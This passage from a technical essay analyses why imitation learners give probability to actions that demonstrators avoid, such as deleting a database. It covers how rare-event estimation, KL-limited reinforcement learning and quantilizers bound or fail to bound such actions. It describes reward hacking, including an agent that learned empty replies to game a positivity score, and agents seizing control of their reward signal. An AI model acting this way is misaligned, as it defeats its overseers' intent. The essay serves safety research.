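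In the example with the strict and lax standards, a restart gets two votes and a deletion gets one. The learner therefore restarts in every new fault, while a Bayesian mixture would give deletion some probability whenever a candidate did. Voting protects less against a standard under which deletion is the only correct response to a power failure. If such standards hold more weight than their competitors when the power first fails, the learner deletes the database. With 2^100 standards, the guarantee allows 100 mistakes, and even one mistake like this may be unacceptable.

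The corresponding guarantee for a fixed record of n examples from an expert who is always correct limits the expected share of wrong answers to

( 16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2^100 standards, a million examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.12%, roughly eight times the cap that log loss gave for a list of 2^100 policies. The improvement lies in the weaker assumption, and the bound is still additive. It also protects against an avoided action only if the true standard counts that action as wrong. A straightforward implementation stores a weight for every standard, so its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and a version that would work for language models is an open problem.

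## Measuring excess probability in a trained model

The formulas so far show how much probability an imitator may give to an avoided event. Testing whether a trained model gives it too much requires an empirical comparison of the imitator's probability b with the demonstrator's probability p.

### What zero occurrences can show

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent samples from the imitator and B never occurs. If B has probability b, the chance of seeing none is (1 − b)^n. This falls below 5% once b exceeds about −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. With 95% confidence, therefore,

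b ≤ 3/n

After 500 simulated faults without a deletion, the upper bound on the probability of a deletion is 0.6%. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes three billion faults without a deletion, and a single deletion in n faults raises the bound to 4.7/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when an event is much rarer than 1/n, the sampled rate is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

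The same rule applies to the demonstrator's record, but the evaluator usually can't get more of that data. An administrator who has handled 500 faults without a deletion has p ≤ 0.6%. Verifying a multiplicative bound, b ≤ C·p, requires a positive lower bound on p, and a record without deletions doesn't provide one, however many samples the evaluator draws from the imitator.

Showing an excess is easier than ruling one out. Suppose the imitator deletes the database 20 times in 10,000 faults and the administrator never does in 10,000. Then the imitator's deletion probability b is at least 0.0013 and the administrator's probability p is at most 0.0003, each with 95% confidence. If both bounds hold, the imitator deletes the database at least four times as often as the administrator.

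The draws must also come from the right contexts. If one fault in a million is a power failure, three billion faults include about 3,000 power failures. Even if the model deletes nothing in any of them, its probability of deletion in a power failure could still be as high as 0.1%. At a site with a power failure every day, that rate would mean one deletion every 2.7 years on average.

If B is a single response in a single context, an evaluator can compute its probability without sampling, by multiplying the language model's token probabilities. But most avoided events include too many wordings and contexts for their probabilities to be added up.

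### Estimating everything the record lacks

The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample. The standard estimate, by Good and Turing, is the share of the sample made up of outcomes that occur exactly once. If five of an administrator's 500 recorded actions occur only once each, the estimate is 1%. This works because removing an entry leaves its action absent from the rest of the record exactly when that action occurred once.

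An imitator that reserves probability for unrecorded actions needs an estimate of the missing mass, which is also an upper bound on p for each of those actions. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, cite earlier work showing that the Good–Turing estimator achieves a small additive error. They prove that no estimator achieves a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

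The proof uses distributions in which the outcomes come in pairs, each pair half as likely as the one before. Within a pair, one outcome has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but the learner does not know which is which. With some fixed positive probability, the sample includes only one member of some pair and nothing from the rarer pairs. Two distributions that differ only in the order of that pair can then produce the same sample, although one has a missing mass 7/5 times the other's. Any estimator gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

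They prove only that the relative error is above one in 10,000 with a probability above one in 10,000, and they made no serious attempt to improve these constants. The result therefore rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that estimates are poor in practice. Good–Turing achieves a small relative error when rare outcomes follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, but there is no obvious reason why an administrator's reluctance to delete a database should follow such a law. Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would give only the total, without separating the share that belongs to phoning a colleague from the share that belongs to deletion.

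### Invented facts as avoided events

The best theoretical evidence that log loss produces excess probability in language models concerns false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide all plausible responses into valid responses V and errors E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. An error is then an avoided event with p = 0, and b is the model's error rate.

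They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on an equal mix of training responses and randomly chosen errors. In the simplest case, without prompts, they prove that

b ≥ 2 · (share of test items misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the accepted responses.

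The bound comes from adding up the two kinds of misclassification. If the classifier accepts a share f of the errors, each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model gives them a total probability of at least f. If the classifier rejects a share g of the training text, the model gives rejected responses a total probability of at least g − δ. Valid rejected responses receive at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together, so rejected errors receive at least g − δ − |V|/|E|. The two halves of the test count equally, so f + g is twice the misclassification rate.

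Log loss keeps δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all responses in the accepted set A by a factor s and rescale the total to 1. At s = 1, the average log loss changes at a rate of m(A) − d(A). If this rate is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment will end training with δ near zero.

For a worked number, take birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, with no pattern to learn, and the training text sometimes says "I don't know". Let s now be the share of the N training examples that contain the only statement of someone's birthday. Then, with probability at least 99%,

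b ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the model outputs a wrong birthday at least 18.0% of the time. With N = 1 million, this lower bound drops to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner with δ = 0 whose error rate at N = 100 million is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is nearly tight for that N.

The share s is again the Good–Turing estimate of how often the source would state a birthday that the training text doesn't contain. A calibrated model states birthdays about as often as its source, and it can only guess the ones missing from the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever the date was missing would avoid these errors, but its δ would be large.

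The bound matters for restraint when the forbidden cases look arbitrary, as with a list of customers who have asked the company never to touch their records. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, or on facts that tend to appear more than once. A rule against deleting databases is systematic. If a classifier can easily separate forbidden commands from permitted ones, the first term of the general bound is near zero, so the bound is vacuous.

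The theorem also applies only to calibrated models. Further training can make a model less calibrated, as reinforcement learning did with GPT-4. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" need not make any errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. These errors illustrate the problem but do not test the theorem, because the model had been trained beyond log loss.

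### Why a network never outputs zero

In most language models, part of the excess comes from the output formula. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by

m(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ e^(z_j)

and an exponential is never zero. To make an action a billion times rarer than the favourite, the network has to set its logit 20.7 lower. The log-loss gradient, which shrinks with m(a), pushes it there ever more slowly.

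Small probabilities add up over a large vocabulary. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of 10^-7, their total is 0.5% at every step. A response of 1,000 tokens then has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them.

Older language models had the same problem by design. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows each short phrase, and without smoothing it gives almost every possible next word zero probability. To avoid infinite log loss, engineers "smoothed" the counts by giving every word a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) shows that models smoothed with a uniform distribution produce nonsense, while unsmoothed models produce text that is at least locally coherent. Once a smoothed model draws a word that never followed the phrase in training, the next phrase is also new, so the model has to draw from the smoothing distribution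 again.

The paper treats truncation as a way to undo this smoothing. Truncation sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero during generation and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. The paper's own rule, η-sampling, uses a cutoff that depends on the entropy of the prediction. Min-p, a later rule, sets the cutoff at a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.

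All these rules depend on a token's probability, which is a poor guide to whether the demonstrator avoids it. Suppose an imitator restarts and rolls back with probability 0.4925 each, deletes the database with probability 0.01 and phones a colleague with probability 0.005. A cutoff of 0.02 removes both the deletion and the phone call, which the administrator makes in 0.5% of faults. No cutoff can remove the deletion and keep the call, because the deletion is more likely. In an unfamiliar context, a Bayesian mixture may give deletion a probability of 0.1, and the same cutoff would then keep it.

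Truncation can also miss an avoided response made of ordinary tokens. A sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.35, has a probability of about 8 × 10^-10, but a cutoff of 0.02 removes none of them. If truncation keeps 95% of the probability at each step, rescaling makes the sequence 2.8 times as likely.

Sparse output rules let a network output probabilities of exactly zero. Sparsemax, for example, subtracts the same amount from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the results sum to 1. For logits of 1, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, while sparsemax gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training such a network requires a loss that stays finite when an observed action has zero probability. The network can also wrongly assign zero probability to the administrator's rare phone calls.

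Because these settings change the policy, an evaluator has to sample with the ones that the deployed system uses.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling can estimate a rare event's probability from far fewer draws. The evaluator samples from a distribution q that makes B common and weights each occurrence by m(x)/q(x). Suppose a deletion has probability 10^-6 under the imitator and 0.1 under q, and each deletion has weight 10^-5. A thousand draws from q would contain about 100 deletions, giving an estimate of 100 · 10^-5 / 1,000 = 10^-6. The estimate is correct on average only if q can produce every form of B that the imitator can. If q never produces some kind of deletion, the estimate omits that kind's probability, and the sample doesn't reveal the omission.

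Wu and Hilton tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs at random from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words in no particular order, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice. For each distribution they picked 256 tokens whose true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

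Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the model output the token. A third method splits the network's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial states. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination, and both beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for such inputs. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search can find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

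Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the token and returned an estimate of zero, which an evaluator could mistake for proof that the model would never output it. Wu and Hilton had handled these zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

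Parulekar and Liu's own method, multilevel splitting, expresses a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. For example, 10^-9 is the product of nine conditional probabilities of 1/10. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered from token to token. An evaluator who is mainly worried about underestimates may still prefer recombination, because it tends to overestimate.

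Even the true values are uncertain for probabilities this small. A token with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some of the internal states their method visits may not correspond to any possible text, and that its estimates are not certified bounds. The benchmark covers probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for single tokens in very small models.

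Work on larger models has so far checked less extreme probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the query fixed and estimate how often a randomly sampled answer is harmful. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, and used another model to judge the answers. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

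| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To reduce the number of samples needed, they sampled from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request. Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples only caps the probability at 3 × 10^-4, so the comparison provides little check on smaller estimates. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

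These results show that a model can keep a small probability of behaviour it almost always avoids. They do not measure an excess over a demonstrator, since nobody knows how often the people who supplied the training examples would have given such answers. The models had also received safety training, so log loss is not the only possible cause.

Newer methods require less from the evaluator. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They generate prompts from an artificial distribution and use multilevel splitting to find those that cause extremely long or repetitive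 output, with as few as 200 evaluations. The resulting probabilities varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which offers a general framework for rare-event analysis, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting the worst query

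A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release but expect billions from users afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the small set of queries to the large one. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

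Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10^-6 and Q(1,000) is 10^-5. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Multiplying by 5/6 again gives 9.6, so the forecast for Q(10,000) is 6.8 × 10^-5. Another multiplication gives 8.0, so the forecast for Q(100,000) is 3.4 × 10^-4. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, supports a trend of this kind for many distributions, but not all.

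For their main tests, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method forecast too low a probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries.

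They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the model's instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

These checks cover up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue to billions of queries, but they did not test this. They also did not test what happens when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test set. The method works only if the riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest queries in deployment. If one query in a million triggers a separate rule in the model, the ten riskiest of a thousand test queries will probably show no sign of it.

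### Contexts outside the test

Suppose a share q of the faults in deployment are of kinds that the test did not include. The overall probability of deletion is

b = (1 − q) · b_tested + q · b_new

Extensive testing may show that b_tested is below 10^-6, but b_new could still be as high as 1. The evaluator therefore needs q, another missing mass. If the evaluator has tested every kind of fault in a log of 100,000 deployment faults, and 20 of those kinds appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of q is about 0.02%. The cap on b is then roughly 2 × 10^-4, which is 200 times the cap for the tested kinds, and further tests on those kinds barely lower it.

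Drawing test cases from deployment removes the gap in principle, because new kinds of fault appear at their natural rate. Eshra and colleagues report that OpenAI estimates rates of unwanted behaviour by simulating deployment-like conversations, but that these estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. They also stop being valid if the mix of contexts changes or someone searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

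If the evaluator can name a context, simulating it directly takes far fewer samples. Simulating 3,000 power failures gives the same 0.1% cap as waiting for them among three billion ordinary faults. If power failures do make up one fault in a million, they then add at most 10^-9 to the overall probability of deletion. A context that nobody thought to simulate can add as much as its entire share of deployment.

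## When an optimiser is held close to the imitator

An imitator that deletes the database once in a million faults may pass every test and do little harm, as long as people only draw actions from it. Developers of language models usually take the imitator as a base policy and train it further by reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that it earns more reward. To keep the new policy π close to the imitator m, many limit or penalise KL(π||m). This is reverse KL with the imitator in place of the demonstrator, and it doesn't rule out any action completely, because the imitator's softmax never outputs zero.

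### The price of making an event certain

Suppose the reward counts how many alerts stop after each action. Deleting the database stops all of them, so π earns more the more often it deletes. Call the deletion B, with probability b under the imitator. The way to make B certain at the lowest divergence is to condition the imitator on B, which means dropping every history outside B and rescaling the rest. Each remaining history becomes 1/b times as likely, so

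KL( m(·|B) || m ) = Σ m(x|B) ln(1/b) = ln(1/b)

No policy that always does B has a divergence below ln(1/b), because merging all outcomes into "B" and "not B" cannot increase the divergence and still leaves ln(1/b). Making a one-in-a-million event certain therefore takes 13.8 nats. With a budget of 20 nats, π can make any event certain if its probability is at least e^−20, or about 2 × 10^-9. With 10 nats, π can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million deletion to 76%.

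Measuring the divergence from the demonstrator would be safer, but fully safe only when p is zero. If the administrator deletes the database once in a trillion faults, a budget of 20 nats measured from the administrator allows π to delete it in up to 74% of faults.

Many developers subtract a penalty, β·KL(π||m), from the reward instead of setting a budget. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this penalty is

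π(x) = m(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z rescales the total to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the imitator as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. If deletion earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the odds of deletion go up by a factor of e^(1/β). For b = 10^-6, a β of 0.1 gives a deletion probability of 2.2%, and a β of 0.05 gives 99.8%. Halving one training setting turns a rare accident into normal behaviour.

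These figures describe an ideal optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning has to find B first, either by sampling it or by reaching it through smaller changes that each raise the reward.

### Best-of-N and quantilizers

Best-of-N sampling applies the same kind of pressure without any training. If the reward ranks deletion above everything else, the method deletes whenever at least one of the N draws is a deletion, which has probability

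1 − (1 − b)^N ≤ N·b

With b = 10^-6, this probability is 0.1% for a thousand draws and 95% for three million. Best-of-N finds avoided responses in the same way that it finds the good responses the coverage principle is about.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N from its base policy. Many papers state this formula as the exact value. The paper gives an example with two equally likely responses, one of which has a higher reward. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better response, so the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so unlikely that the N draws almost never include the same one twice.

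A quantilizer's definition limits how much more likely it can make any event. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned about utility functions that omit something their designers care about, such as one that rewards making money on the stock market but doesn't penalize causing a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. It multiplies the probability of those actions by 1/q and drops the others, so no event becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, even if the designers never identified that event as a danger.

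The table compares the methods when b = 10^-6 and the reward ranks deletion first.

| Method | KL from the imitator | Largest probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | at most 5.9 nats | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.1% |
| Any policy within 5.9 nats | 5.9 nats | 48% |
| Any policy within 13.8 nats | 13.8 nats | 100% |

At the same KL divergence, free optimisation can make the deletion almost 500 times as likely as best-of-N does. KL is an average, so an optimiser can use the whole allowance on one event. Best-of-N and the quantilizer bound the max-divergence, which limits the ratio π(x)/m(x) for every outcome.

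Both caps are relative to the imitator. If the administrator never deletes anything, a quantilizer built on the administrator's true policy never does either, because its cap is a thousand times zero. The same quantilizer built on the imitator may delete once in a thousand faults. With q = 10^-6 it always deletes, which makes it the same policy as the imitator conditioned on B.

### Why two small divergences do not add up

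Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that for any ε > 0, however small, KL(π||d) can be infinite even when KL(π||m) and KL(d||m) are both at most ε. This can't happen with an ordinary distance, because the triangle inequality guarantees that if π is near m and m is near d, then π is fairly near d.

The proof needs only one yes-or-no event. Let the demonstrator never do B, and let m and π both do it with probability ε/2, for an ε of at most 1. Then

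- KL(π||m) = 0, because the two policies are identical;
- KL(d||m) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε;
- KL(π||d) = ∞, because π sometimes does what d never does.

With ε = 0.01, π deletes the database in one fault out of 200, although the optimiser has changed nothing here. The harm comes entirely from measuring closeness to m when the safety argument was about d. Both small divergences are the ones that developers can hope to achieve.

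### An exception added to every candidate

The main theorem of the 2024 paper bounds how much KL an optimiser needs when the base policy is a Bayesian mixture. The mixture ξ is Solomonoff's. Its candidates are all the policies that a computer program can express, and the prior weight halves for each extra bit of program length. Trusted humans took the first k actions of the history, and the optimiser acts after that.

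Let U be the total reward over the agent's lifetime, let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any target below the highest expected reward the agent could achieve from here. Then some policy exceeds v while its divergence from ξ, over the whole rest of the lifetime, is at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K( v·ξ(h) ) + c

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes an object or, for an event, recognises it. The constant c covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The third term is needed because the program in the proof searches for a policy and needs a target to determine when to stop. It can compute expected reward only after scaling by ξ(h), so it must contain the scaled target.

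The proof pairs every candidate ν with a rival ν′, like the one that differed from the administrator only during power failures. ν′ is identical to ν until E happens, then runs the search and follows the policy π* it finds, whose expected reward is above v. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.

As in that example, no recorded action can separate the two before E, so the posterior ratio is still the prior ratio when E happens, whether the record contains a thousand actions or a trillion. This is true for every ν, and the posterior weights of all the candidates add up to 1, so the rivals together hold at least 2^−Δ of the weight. All of them now follow π*. For every sequence a of later actions, therefore,

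ξ(a|h) ≥ 2^−Δ · π*(a|h), and so KL(π*||ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats

The first inequality is dominance applied to the reward-maximising policy π* instead of the demonstrator. Dominance therefore stops the mixture from giving π* a very small probability, just as it stops the mixture from omitting what the administrator does. No term in Δ depends on the demonstrator.

The theorem in the 2024 preprint gives the bound as Δ divided by log 2, so its value depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2, log 2 is 1, the divergence is in bits, and the statement matches the proof. With natural logarithms, the printed bound for Δ = 100 is 144 nats, whereas the proof gives 69.3 nats. The printed bound still holds, but it is about twice as loose as necessary.

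### More data hardly helps

Δ also does not depend on k, the number of trusted actions. A longer record matters only because it makes simple events more likely to have happened already, which raises K(E) for the first event that is still new. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing to happen to a person in the past month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life.

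They prove that this effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the event "it is now step T" cannot happen before step T, and recognising it takes about K(T) bits. Most nine-digit numbers take around 30 bits to write down, but a billion takes far fewer, and there is always a later round number with a short description.

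An agent that isn't in a hurry can copy the imitator until such an event happens. While π copies the imitator, its divergence doesn't grow, so the full budget is still available when E happens.

The theorem is most worrying for agents with long lifetimes and a limit that developers set per token. Cohen and colleagues call c small but give no number. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, and a program containing a search tree would probably not fit. If Δ were 1,000 bits, π* would take 693 nats, far more than the budget for one conversation. But an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, which would be enough. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of nats required, so the actual number may be lower.

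The theorem also does not address whether π* is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that near-maximal reward tends to require bad outcomes when the reward leaves out some of what people care about. Their example is an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and keeps people from interfering.

### Why they reject total variation

Cohen and colleagues find that limiting total variation distance to the imitator is worse than limiting KL, even when the imitator is perfect. They prove that under a total variation limit, the optimiser raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward. If it had raised the probability of any other action, it could move a little of that probability to a reward-maximising one, which would increase expected reward without increasing the distance.

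This limit is an additive bound in the sense used earlier, so setting it to 0.01 lets π delete the database 1% of the time if deletion has the highest reward, even though the true administrator never deletes it. A limit on KL to a perfect imitator would at least rule out the deletion.

### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model continued a conversation in which the agent under training wrote a teacher's lines and unmodified Mixtral wrote a student's. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy for the KL limit.

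They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not get it to work. Once the agent had found a strategy with high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised the penalty, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that cannot exceed a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, it sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use. They raised the budget from zero to its final value over the first half of training. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent collected much less reward than the others.

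With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to give empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, and the scoring model rated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many fit into one episode, and the agent made room for more by switching from double to single line spacing. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after several empty exchanges Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent could not keep every reply empty or change the spacing, but it used nearly all its budget moving towards the same behaviour and partly succeeded.

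Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows which policy won and how often, with 95% margins of error of two to five percentage points.

| Pair | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

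They also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the episode came after the switch to silence. The lower average did not bring behaviour closer to the base model's, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence instead.

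Cohen and colleagues think that fewer than one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations has a teacher who keeps giving empty replies to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent, while staying within 10 nats of the imitator, Mixtral, is more than 10 nats from the demonstrators, the people who wrote Mixtral's training text. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has counted such teachers in that text. The result supports the claim that a modest budget is enough to produce a simple and unwelcome behaviour. It is weaker evidence that log loss had inflated that behaviour's probability.

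Cohen and colleagues point out that the theory and the experiment also differ in why the policy is simple. In the theorem, the dangerous policy has a short description because "maximise the reward" is short. In the experiment, the teacher's silence is simple for other reasons, so the experiment did not test whether optimal policies are simple. They say the main limitation of their negative results is that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm. They also say that both Mixtral and their reinforcement learning were too weak to validate the theory directly. They defend using Solomonoff induction as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, which real systems may come to resemble.

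Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the result to adversarial images, where a search within a small distance of a real picture finds one that fools a classifier. The same commenter suggested penalising text that looks abnormal in summary as well as token by token, but doubted that this was easy to get right. Others objected that a policy held close to human behaviour gives up much of what a superhuman system could offer, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken any of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach aims only for "decently-superhuman" performance.

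Their proposed repair keeps the KL limit but replaces the mixture with a pessimistic base policy that underestimates the demonstrator's probabilities. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) changes the agent's beliefs about reward instead. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids novel schemes because it has much to lose. If L is 1,000, a 1% chance of −L lowers expected reward by 10 points, which is more than a new scheme could gain in nine steps.

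### KL penalties in current practice

In the abstract of the 2025 version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues write that all cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents held by KL to a purely predictive base policy. Several published training recipes no longer fit that description. Lambert traces the change in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models. When researchers first trained language models on human preferences in 2019, they chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% per update, to stay near it. Later recipes used a small fixed β. Many recipes for reasoning models, which are rewarded for answers that a program can check, then dropped the KL penalty.

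Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither the penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. His explanation is that checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. That is a reason to trust the reward more, but it has no bearing on side effects that the checking program does not check for, such as an agent deleting a database while producing a correct answer.

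Some developers keep the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a recipe for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares a penalty coefficient of 0.005 with no penalty. Without the penalty, the agent's actions became much less varied, and its scores on recorded steps were a worse guide to its success on live tasks. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that token-level KL penalties became popular as reasoning models began to write longer chains of thought. Its method penalises divergence from a policy whose weights are a moving average of the trained network's own. This reference policy changes during training, so the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the network can move from the original imitator.

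The newer constraints that Lambert describes have the same gap. During a large agent run, the network that generates the text and the network being trained can become different, which makes learning unstable. Several 2026 recipes therefore ignore tokens on which the two differ too much. This keeps single updates small but doesn't limit their combined effect. If each update could raise the probability of deletion by a factor of at most 1.1, 145 updates could still multiply it by a million.

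Without a penalty, the imitator's low probability b for an event matters mainly as a starting point for training. If b = 10^-9, the event will probably not appear in 100,000 trial responses, so training cannot reinforce it directly, although rewarding smaller changes along the way can make it more common. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find a policy that solves the task and is close in KL to the original. But if deleting the database is the only way to earn the reward, even the closest policy that always earns it is the imitator conditioned on deletion, at a KL distance of ln(1/b).

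## Building a learner that underestimates and asks for help

An optimiser can exploit any probability that its base policy gives to an action the demonstrator avoids. One remedy is an imitator that never gives such an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Cohen and colleagues described such a learner in the 2022 paper. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of every action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

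### The lowest plausible probability

Like a Bayesian mixture, the learner starts with a list of candidate demonstrators and a prior weight for each. Before every action it goes through four steps:

1. It updates the candidates' weights, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the ones worth taking seriously. A candidate stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. The developer sets α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
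3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it.
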